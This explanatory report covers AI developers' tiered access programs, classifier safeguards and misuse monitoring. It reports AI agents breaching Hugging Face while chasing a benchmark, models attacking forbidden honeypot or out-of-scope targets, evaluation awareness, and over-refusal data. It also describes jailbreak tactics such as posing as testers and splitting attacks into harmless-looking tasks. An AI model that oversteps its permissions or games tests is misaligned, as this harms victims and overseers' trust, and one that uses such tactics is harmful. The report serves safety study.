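Removing the outer layer made almost no difference to these requests. Blue may still be useful for ordinary defensive work such as code review, which the test left out. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates across the leading models, and Blue barely helped with the most advanced tasks.

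Red users gained more from broader permissions than from a more capable model. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits, but Sol did better on a harder exploit test in its standard setting and on a test that combined finding vulnerabilities with reporting them well.

OpenAI also required hardware security keys, small physical devices used to log in, for all individual Daybreak accounts from 1 September. It urged customers to use a mode that reviews an AI agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. The review guards against mistakes by the model as well as misuse by the customer.

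### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In September OpenAI followed the same pattern with GPT-6 Astra, planning to limit the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. By November it was letting more organizations and individual researchers test Astra for defensive work through Daybreak Blue, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026).

OpenAI released the specialized model on 5 November. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a system trained to find and confirm exploitable vulnerabilities within limits set by researchers. OpenAI staged the release even among customers it had already approved for Daybreak Red, starting with a selected group and planning to include the rest over the following weeks.

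The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, lists the new safeguards. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements, more frequent check-ins between the model and the company during high-risk work, and monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. The article also reports that some security researchers complained that Blue's limits left them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the restrictions removed.

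A customer's software can access the Red models through a single name ending in "latest". OpenAI's developer page, *Daybreak Red*, lists GPT-5.6-Cyber as the default model for that name. OpenAI can therefore substitute a newer model without customers having to change their software, though it must still approve each customer.

### How Anthropic combined its two programs

For six months Anthropic ran two access programs. Project Glasswing gave chosen organizations Mythos Preview and later Mythos models, and in June it grew by about 150 members. The first Cyber Verification Program accepted applications, but it offered only the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, with some safeguards relaxed. A security team outside Glasswing therefore could not get a Mythos model, even if it proved its identity.

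Anthropic ended that division on 6 October with *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every tier now includes Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and later models, so the tiers differ in the tasks they allow, not in the model. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier, the news outlet CNA reported.

This gives older partners an advantage. A new applicant for Specialized Access must show that it has authority to test critical systems, explain what it can't do with Red Team Access, and go through a review that involves the US government. Glasswing members need no new approval for the models they already use. Anthropic tells most operators of critical infrastructure that Defense Access is enough, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for the top tier.

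Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Help Net Security gives the results for Opus 5.5, which made five attempts at each challenge. With public access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they interrupted none, and the model completed 34.

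No safeguard intervened in the last group, so its 16 failures came from the limits of the model. The test shows that Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, still blocks most offensive work. It does not measure how often Defense Access blocks legitimate investigations, which would matter more to most applicants. The test also used only ten challenges, and a different set might have produced quite different numbers.

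### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

The public Fable and the restricted Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, a design Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June and has kept. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes the latest versions. Fable 5.2's classifiers block high-risk cybersecurity work, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Mythos 5.2 answers these requests itself if the user's approval covers the work.

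With the fallback, people whom the classifiers stop by mistake may still get a useful answer. But the answer comes from a weaker model, which can confuse anyone comparing results. IntuitionLabs (2026) advises scientists to record which model answered, when, and whether a fallback occurred, and to repeat important analyses.

The design also lets Anthropic relax the safeguards for one group of users without training another model for them. Both versions of 5.2 cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of Mythos Preview's price in April, so approved users pay the same rates as the public.

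The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that anyone who gets a dangerous request past the classifiers on Fable, its public product, reaches the same model that Anthropic reserves for approved users under the name Mythos. OpenAI keeps its cyber models separate, so someone who gets past the safeguards on a public model doesn't gain whatever extra skill OpenAI trained into the restricted one. That extra skill was modest for GPT-5.6-Cyber but may be larger for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI says beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

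### The two schemes side by side

| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, and early testing of Astra | Defense Access: Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks |
| Authorized attacks | Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber, with GPT-6 Cyber for selected customers first | Red Team Access: the same models with still fewer blocks, for up to 75 people |
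| Tests of the most critical systems | No separate tier | Specialized Access: the fewest blocks, for up to 25 people |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Individuals for Defense Access only; organizations for all tiers |
| Account security | Hardware keys for individual accounts | Phishing-resistant login, which becomes compulsory for Defense Access on 15 December 2026 |
| Work for clients | Through approved partners | Separate approval for each service or product |
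| Use without data retention | Possible limits, especially for permissive models | Only with an exemption |

Google has also begun releasing models this way. Shao reports that Google first emphasized a small, cheap model for repeatedly scanning large amounts of code, a description that fits Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, though Shao doesn't name the model. Through its Fairwind Program, Google now also offers vetted defenders its most advanced model, Gemini 4 Argon, without the cyber guardrails. Like Anthropic, Google seems to be giving approved users the same model as the public, but with different safeguards.

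### Help without direct access to the model

Many organizations have nobody who could use these models well, even if a developer approved them for access. OpenAI tries to reach these organizations through companies they already hire. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners that can use Daybreak models for their customers. The partner keeps the access and agrees with the customer on which systems to test.

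Working through partners brings the benefits to more people without requiring OpenAI to vet every customer, but OpenAI then depends on those partners to keep each job within its agreed limits. OpenAI lists identity checks, logging, monitoring and human oversight as possible safeguards, depending on the work, but doesn't promise all of them for every job.

Anthropic also widened access, but more gradually. In October it accepted applications from firms whose staff use Claude on a client's behalf, but not for products built on the restricted models. It later accepted applications for defensive products, but only if customers can't instruct the model or see its raw output.

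Business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, to scan code and track repairs, even if they haven't joined the verification program. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) launched a program that sends models, engineers and threat research to defenders of critical infrastructure, and a free scanning service for open-source projects. The scanning service lets volunteer maintainers benefit from the strongest models without proving they have the skill to use them safely.

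### Why developers want to keep records

Some customers ask for zero data retention to protect their privacy. Under this arrangement, the developer stores neither their requests nor the model's answers. If an approved user turned out to be an attacker, the developer would want to examine those conversations but would have no record of them.

A single request often reveals little. Questions about how a company's login system works or how to test a stolen password are ordinary, but a long series of them aimed at one company might be the start of a break-in. Anthropic's safeguards look for patterns across several requests, which is difficult if no record of them is kept. Human reviewers also need a record when an automated system raises an alarm. Anthropic limits its program on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, because Bedrock does not yet support human review of those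 alarms. OpenAI's April warning about its permissive models reflected the same need to see how customers use them.

Anthropic makes an exception to its rule for organizations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention. They can also use the verification program for internal work without data retention. Some customers with relaxed safeguards are therefore also monitored less, which weakens protection when records might be most useful.

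The company is trying to remove that conflict through Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store its requests and answers in its own cloud, where automated monitoring checks them. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe have been testing it. Other users of the latest Fable and Mythos models accept 30 days of storage for safety monitoring.

Storing data for safety is separate from training models on it. OpenAI told Daybreak customers in November that they could still refuse to have their data used for training.

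### Programs for biology

Approval for cybersecurity work does not relax the safeguards on biology. A penetration tester with Red Team Access is still subject to Anthropic's ordinary biology safeguards, because knowing about software is not evidence of a legitimate need for advanced help with pathogens.

The public restrictions are also broad. In August Anthropic said that Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development, leaving biologists and chemists with the older Opus models. It was working with the US government on a program to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. In September IntuitionLabs described this Life Sciences Verification Program as invite-only, but Help Net Security later reported that organizations could apply. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access* is only a form for registering interest, and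 Anthropic promises to contact organizations that may be eligible.

OpenAI has two access routes for biologists. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models, and researchers who need GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, apply separately. To get access to the general models, applicants must prove their identity, their connection to their institution and their authority to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must also fit the institution's mission.

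The laboratory then describes its intended work and may use the program only for what OpenAI approves. Approved uses can include developing vaccines, analysing genomes, protecting public health or teaching students under supervision. On the application form, the laboratory also answers questions about insider threats, covering channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for watching for threats from staff.

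If the laboratory suspects misuse of the program or unauthorized access, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund. The laboratory must also cover OpenAI's costs if a violation leads to claims by others, unless the laboratory is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

These terms make the institution responsible for much of the supervision. This is sensible because OpenAI can see what a scientist asks the model but not what happens in the laboratory. The program therefore depends on OpenAI admitting institutions that supervise their scientists carefully.

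## How do developers turn real-world use into better safeguards?

When a laboratory reports misuse of its access, as OpenAI's biology terms require, OpenAI can suspend the account, find out why its safeguards failed to stop the misuse, and fix them. Developers try to learn from ordinary use in the same way. They collect signs of misuse, investigate them, act against the accounts involved, write new tests, retrain the model or its classifiers, and release the result. Then they check whether the change stopped more misuse and whether it blocked more legitimate work.

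Developers keep improving safeguards even while a model stays the same, because a safeguard that was strong enough at launch can become too weak. In April, Help Net Security reported a warning from OpenAI that sophisticated attackers were already getting more out of existing models by giving them more computing power for each task.

### From an alarm to a new safeguard

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, describes most of these steps. Suppose someone with an ordinary account asks Astra to combine several exploits into one attack. Software that scans the conversation raises the first alarm. A fast classifier checks only whether the subject is cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it is, a slower model identifies the kind of risk the answer poses and blocks the answer if the risk is too high.

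For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers, which monitor the numbers inside the model while it writes. When those numbers resemble the patterns that come before harmful content, the system pauses the answer and resumes it only if it passes a separate check.

OpenAI also looks for patterns across an account's requests, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. An account that exceeds a set level of risk may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a person examines it.

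Developers also learn from people outside the company. Some people report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and bug bounties pay for such reports. OpenAI also gave four private testing firms more information than ordinary users get, including which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. It asked the firms for full records of their attacks so that its staff could reproduce and fix any weakness.

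Partners can supply similar lessons before a model reaches many customers. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests with Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment. The tests, in a controlled laboratory, went from requests to map a network to unauthorized actions on devices. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026).

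If an investigation confirms the concern about an account, OpenAI can stop short of a ban and instead monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw advanced cyber or biology capabilities, or invite the user to apply for a trusted access program. It also trained Astra to follow a stricter policy for high-risk accounts and refuse most dual-use cyber work it would normally help with. A company that serves many people through the API can attach an identifier to each person's requests, which lets OpenAI restrict one person without cutting off the rest.

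Developers can then turn the case into a test. OpenAI checks its misuse monitor against borderline conversations from real traffic, cases from its investigators, and artificial examples of misuse it has not yet seen. It also retries old jailbreaks on new models, which is known as regression testing.

Next, staff retrain the model, the classifiers or both. Each new model requires some retraining because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI therefore trains a separate set of activation classifiers for each one.

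Before release, a developer can estimate the effect of a change by replaying old conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company took real conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. An automated grader then counted the new answers that broke the rules. From these counts, OpenAI predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy.

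OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 replay its own past conversations and comparing the results with what had happened. The median estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer problems. That is accurate enough to notice a common fault but less useful for a serious attack, which might not appear in the sample. A replay also changes only the last answer, so it can't show how an attacker would have responded to the new one.

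### Why one alarm is weak evidence

Malicious requests are rare, so most alarms from even an accurate classifier are false. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It produces 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it also flags about 90 of the 95 malicious requests but only about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones, so almost half of the remaining alarms are correct.

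The same calculation is shorter with odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds that a request is malicious by 0.95 / 0.01, or 95. The odds start at about 1 to 10,000 and rise to about 1 to 105 after one alarm and about 0.9 to 1 after two.

Independence means that the second check is no more likely to flag a harmless request that the first check flagged than any other harmless request. This is doubtful in practice, because a penetration tester's honest request for an exploit can look just like an attacker's, so both checks may flag it. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 remain instead of 100, and fewer than 2% of the remaining alarms are correct. Similarly, a malicious request that gets past the first check may also be likely to get past the second.

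| Checks applied to 1,000,000 requests | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two independent classifiers | about 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| Two classifiers, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | about 90 | about 5,000 | 1.8% |

OpenAI tries to reduce this overlap in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers. This can remove errors caused by shared training examples, but not errors caused by ambiguous requests.

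Account history helps because it adds information that the request doesn't contain. Suppose that among accounts with a suspicious past, 1 request in 100 is malicious. Out of 10,000 such requests, the same classifier gives 95 correct alarms and 99 false ones. A single alarm about these accounts indicates malice about as reliably as two independent alarms about the general public.

Repeated alarms are also informative, but simply counting them would single out many of the people whom access programs are supposed to help. If false alarms were independent, an innocent user who makes 20 requests would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off three or more. But a security researcher asks similar questions all day, so one false alarm makes others more likely.

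Verified identity can help tell these users apart. A developer that knows an account belongs to a testing firm can expect frequent alarms and look instead for work that doesn't fit the firm's business. Identity checks also make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Neither account history nor verified identity is conclusive, because a thief who takes over an account gets both. OpenAI plans for this threat.

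The calculation also explains why developers match their response to the strength of the evidence. One alarm justifies a second automated check, which takes few resources, but it is a poor reason to ban someone.

### Research on better classifiers

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) proposes that developers should expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for new ones and quickly train a defence from the few examples they see. A system's safety then depends partly on how quickly its developer can repair it. To repair a classifier, however, the developer must obtain a large amount of suitable training data at short notice.

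*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to generate training data for safeguards. The team, mostly at Anthropic, wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a model may and may not discuss. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers for each category, and the team varied them through translation and paraphrase, then trained classifiers on the results. When a new danger appears, staff can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

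The system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the answer. After each token, the second classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, so it could stop the model mid-sentence.

The team tested a prototype through a bug bounty. It invited 405 people to seek answers to ten dangerous questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field. The team estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, but nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report looked like a success at first, but it came from a fault in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. Bounties can therefore expose weaknesses that a test of the classifier alone would miss.

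This prototype refused far too many harmless requests for general use, so the team trained an improved version. On artificial jailbreak attempts that the team had kept out of the training data, the protected model refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The new classifiers increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. These results are encouraging, but the bounty tested the earlier prototype, so it doesn't show that the cheaper, more permissive version would also have withstood human attackers.

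A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed the remaining weaknesses and the computing power required. Further tests had shown that a classifier can miss harm if it checks an answer without the question, so the Anthropic team replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks both together. The team then built a two-stage version in which a small classifier screened all traffic and passed only about 10% to a larger one.

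The team counted a weakness as high-risk if it let users get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | High-risk weaknesses | Test queries | Weaknesses per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
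| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half that of the older design, but it is based on only two weaknesses. If the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the new one's favour about one time in four. The main advantage of the two-stage design is that it was about as robust as the single exchange classifier but used less than a fifth of the computing.

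The final system reduced the cost further with linear probes. A probe uses the activations, which are the numbers the model has already computed while writing. It estimates the probability of harm as

p = σ(w · a + b).

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, and b is a constant. The function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced the activations. In training, the team averaged the probe's raw scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word would not cause a whole answer to be flagged.

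In the final system, a probe screens every exchange, and a probe and a separate classifier together examine the suspicious ones. The probe and classifier appeared to pick up different signals, which would make their errors overlap less, although nobody has shown that the errors are independent.

When the team ran the system in the background on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. At the new rate, the earlier example would produce 500 alarms per million requests. Even if the system caught all 100 malicious requests, 400 alarms would be false.

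More than 1,700 hours of attacks on the final system produced no jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions as fully as an unprotected model would. This is limited evidence of security, because bounty participants had also found no such jailbreak for the earlier two-stage design, but experts outside the bounty later found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

OpenAI has automated much of its search for jailbreaks. It used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to look for universal jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models, and it trains new models on attacks written by other AI models. On a fixed set of hostile cyber prompts, Astra refused 91.5% without help from outside classifiers, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply memorized those. But OpenAI chose prompts meant to defeat earlier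 models, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, look worse than it would in normal use.

Before Astra's release, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and added protections against them. The four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers could read the safeguards' internal rules and the model's reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference.

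### Learning from conversations while protecting privacy

A developer can learn more by studying more conversations, but users have good reasons to keep them private. For the replay method, OpenAI used only conversations from ChatGPT users who allow the company to improve its models with their data. To study factual errors, it used conversations that users had flagged, after removing details that could identify those users.

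These samples can show what ordinary users ask for and where a model fails them. They are less useful for finding misuse, because an attacker can refuse to share data.

Misuse monitoring therefore has to cover people who don't contribute to such samples. Software can check a conversation as it happens without the developer storing it afterwards. For example, OpenAI combines its monitoring of AI agents with zero data retention. The system looks for signs that Astra is acting outside the user's instructions and can pause or end the conversation. However, OpenAI can't always explain in detail why the system intervened, which makes a mistaken interruption harder to investigate and turn into a new test.

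Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the customer keeps the records, but Anthropic then depends more on the customer if an alarm needs human investigation.

Some API requests to Astra carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI's agent monitor can examine each of these requests, but it can't join them into a full history or pause the conversation automatically. It therefore has to assess each request almost in isolation, which is when false alarms are the greatest problem.

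### Checking for wrongly blocked work

A developer could stop all misuse by refusing every request, so a test of safeguards also has to include harmless requests. OpenAI made its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol deliberately strict at first, and they blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Users could retry a blocked request on a less capable model while OpenAI worked to reduce the effect on honest users.

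SecureBio, an outside organization, tested the protected models for both missed refusals and unnecessary refusals in biology. It gave them some requests that it thought they should refuse and others that it considered harmless.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to refuse that the model refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless requests that the model allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards stopped more dangerous requests, but the share of harmless requests they refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. OpenAI's own biology test of the model without its outer safeguards also found an increase, from 1.1% to 2.2%. Neither test measured how much harm the additional refusals prevent, so the results can't show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile.

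In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared Astra's public version with the version for approved defenders in Daybreak Blue. The public version completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a vulnerability is real, and the Blue version completed 92%. For simulated attacks, the rates were 7.4% and 76.9%.

Blue still completed only 3.5% of the most advanced requests, but it restored a good deal of ordinary security work that the public safeguards had blocked. A developer that tested only the most advanced requests would have missed that benefit.

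### Why Fable 5.2 blocked fewer requests

Anthropic loosened its safeguards with Fable 5.2, the public version of its latest model. In early testing across three of its products, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones.

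A developer can reduce the number of blocked requests by making a classifier better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, or by raising the score at which it blocks, which lets more of both through. Readers can't tell from the number of blocks alone which change the developer made.

The published 55% reduction in blocks could mean that Anthropic improved the classifier or only made it more lenient. Suppose that Fable 5.1 blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful and 900 harmless. Fable 5.2 would then block 450. If the classifier improved, those 450 might include all 100 harmful requests and only 350 harmless ones. If it only became more lenient, 55 of the 100 harmful requests might now get through.

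Anthropic's claim about robustness is meant to rule out the second outcome, but it needs independent support. Giving both versions the same labelled requests would be one good check. Experts could also examine a sample of the real requests that Fable 5.1 would have blocked and Fable 5.2 allowed. Using the same requests matters because a change in users or their requests would change the number of blocks even if the safeguards stayed the same.

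The percentages also don't show how often Fable blocked honest users in the first place, so they don't show how often it still does, which matters more to a biologist than the improvement. If 5.1 wrongly blocked one biology request in ten, a 40% reduction would still leave about one in 17 wrongly blocked.

Compared with other recent Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested. This has little bearing on a count of blocks in ordinary use, but it could make the whole system look safer in a robustness test if the models behave more cautiously when suspicious. Anthropic acknowledges that the suspicion makes the models' real-world behaviour harder to predict.

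### GPT-6 Cyber and the planted target

Fable's safeguards are mainly meant to control users, but OpenAI also has to control what its models do on their own. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI said the evidence suggested they had been intent on solving ExploitGym, a test of exploit skills, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI used the incident to build a new test, ExploitGym Honeypot.

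In ExploitGym, a model has to break into a specified target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. For the new test, OpenAI selected very difficult problems and put a second flag in the surrounding equipment, which the model had no permission to attack. This equipment was easier to break into than the assigned target, which gave a model that kept failing at its task an incentive to cheat.

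GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI ran both models without their usual cyber safeguards, so these rates don't describe normal use.

OpenAI later ran the test on its specialized models. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds in 99.93% of runs without safety instructions and in 100% with them. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, stayed within bounds in 94.49% of runs without the instructions, according to ETV Bharat. The share of runs without instructions that went out of bounds fell from 5.51% to 0.07%.

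This is a large improvement on the behaviour that OpenAI set out to correct, but seven violations in 10,000 runs could still matter for a company that runs thousands of agents at once. Even a model that stays in bounds for 1,400 runs in a row could have a true failure rate of about 0.2%.

It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Cyber had encountered a similar situation in training. OpenAI said that it had not trained Astra on environments designed to imitate this test or the Hugging Face incident. But GPT-6 Cyber is a further trained version of Astra, and The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reported that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the incident. If that is right, the score shows that the model learned how to behave in this particular situation, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a different temptation.

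Astra had a perfect score on OpenAI's planted target but still broke the rules in another test. The UK AI Security Institute put it in simulated security exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled out using it. GPT-6 Cyber may do better, but its honeypot score can't establish that.

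The institute's result is also hard to interpret because Astra often considered in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, that the exercise might be a simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly judged that nothing was real, the result would be weaker evidence of danger. The same suspicion can also make a model look safer than it is, if it obeys the rules because it expects someone to be checking.

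Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognized it was being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

OpenAI tried to account for this by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had written that it might be in a test, so suspicion of being tested is less likely to explain the whole improvement.

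The correction removes cases from the comparison only when a model writes down its suspicions, and OpenAI had no equally direct way to find suspicions the model didn't write down. In a separate test, OpenAI asked models to follow rules about how they wrote their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Astra also tended to write down less of its reasoning.

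## What misuse has monitoring found, and how much does it miss?

OpenAI's tests of Astra showed how the model behaved in situations testers had planned. Outsiders learn what people do with AI models in the real world mostly from threat reports, in which developers describe misuse they have found and stopped. Developers choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse.

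### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming tool. It attributed the activity to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence worked for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

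The group told Claude that its members worked for a security firm and were testing defences. It also split each attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic says it eventually detected the group because the attack was sustained. It does not say when the activity began, so readers can't tell how long the group went unnoticed.

Even a short delay matters when attackers work this fast. In one example, Claude took two to six hours to search a victim's database, copy the contents and sort them by intelligence value. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, during which it banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and worked with the authorities. But a handful of break-ins had succeeded, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams.

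Afterwards, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier. It did not publish an estimate of how much sooner the new defences would have caught GTG-1002.

### Attackers on other people's accounts

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks. According to Anthropic, the activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the password-like codes that programs use to identify themselves to an AI developer's server. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took party donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. The activist then published a service that let anyone search by name for people connected with the targeted political movement.

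The activist used stolen keys, so the activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners, who were legitimate customers. Anthropic found the same problem with criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

Anthropic says it disrupted both operations, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. In its accounts of these two cases, it does not explain what first alerted it. It did disclose how it found a pro-Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, whose operator used Claude every day to write material for a radio station. Anthropic identified the operation only after a tip from outside researchers at INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner. It then removed the account and built automated detection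 for similar behaviour.

Every cyber case in the report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the models Anthropic sells to the public. The company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. That is good news for controlled release, but it has several possible explanations: the safeguards may have worked, attackers may have got past them undetected, or attackers may not have needed a stronger model. Anthropic observes that none of these operations depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Fable had also been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended.

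### What Google learned from outside Gemini

Google has a wider view of misuse than most AI developers because it owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and follows the instructions it gets back. PROMPTSPY can also record how the owner unlocks the phone and stop the owner from uninstalling it.

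The security company ESET identified PROMPTSPY first. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets behind it and found no infected apps in its app store. Google's report includes no start date or number of victims. The attackers had built in a way to send infected phones a new Gemini key if Google disabled the old one.

Google acted earlier against a Chinese-linked espionage group that used Gemini to design an automated system for breaking into networks. The group got no further than attempting to build the system, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), and Google disabled the assets involved. This is the best result monitoring can achieve, although nobody knows whether the group finished the work elsewhere.

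Some AI-assisted attacks leave no trace in Gemini's records. While investigating criminals, Google found that some were planning mass attacks with a zero-day exploit, and it worked with the software's vendor to stop them. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. But it did not believe the model was Gemini, so even perfect monitoring of Gemini would have missed the exploit.

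### OpenAI's influence operations

OpenAI's cases from 2026 include several influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them. These cases are less relevant to cybersecurity, but they show how far an operation can get before a developer stops it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index favorable to Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts in August and judged that the campaign had reached only small audiences.

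Two operations that OpenAI exposed on 8 October had gone further. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that one group, traced to Iran, used ChatGPT to refine articles about the US-Iran conflict and pitch them to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets ran nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The other group, traced to Russia, ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and OpenAI believes its work led politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI banned both groups' accounts and, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*, shared information with the authorities.

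The Russian operators wrote internal reports about their success, but OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims, and the operators had asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. GTG-1002's records were also unreliable, because Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Attackers' records are therefore poor evidence of harm, even when a developer can read them.

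### What outsiders can check

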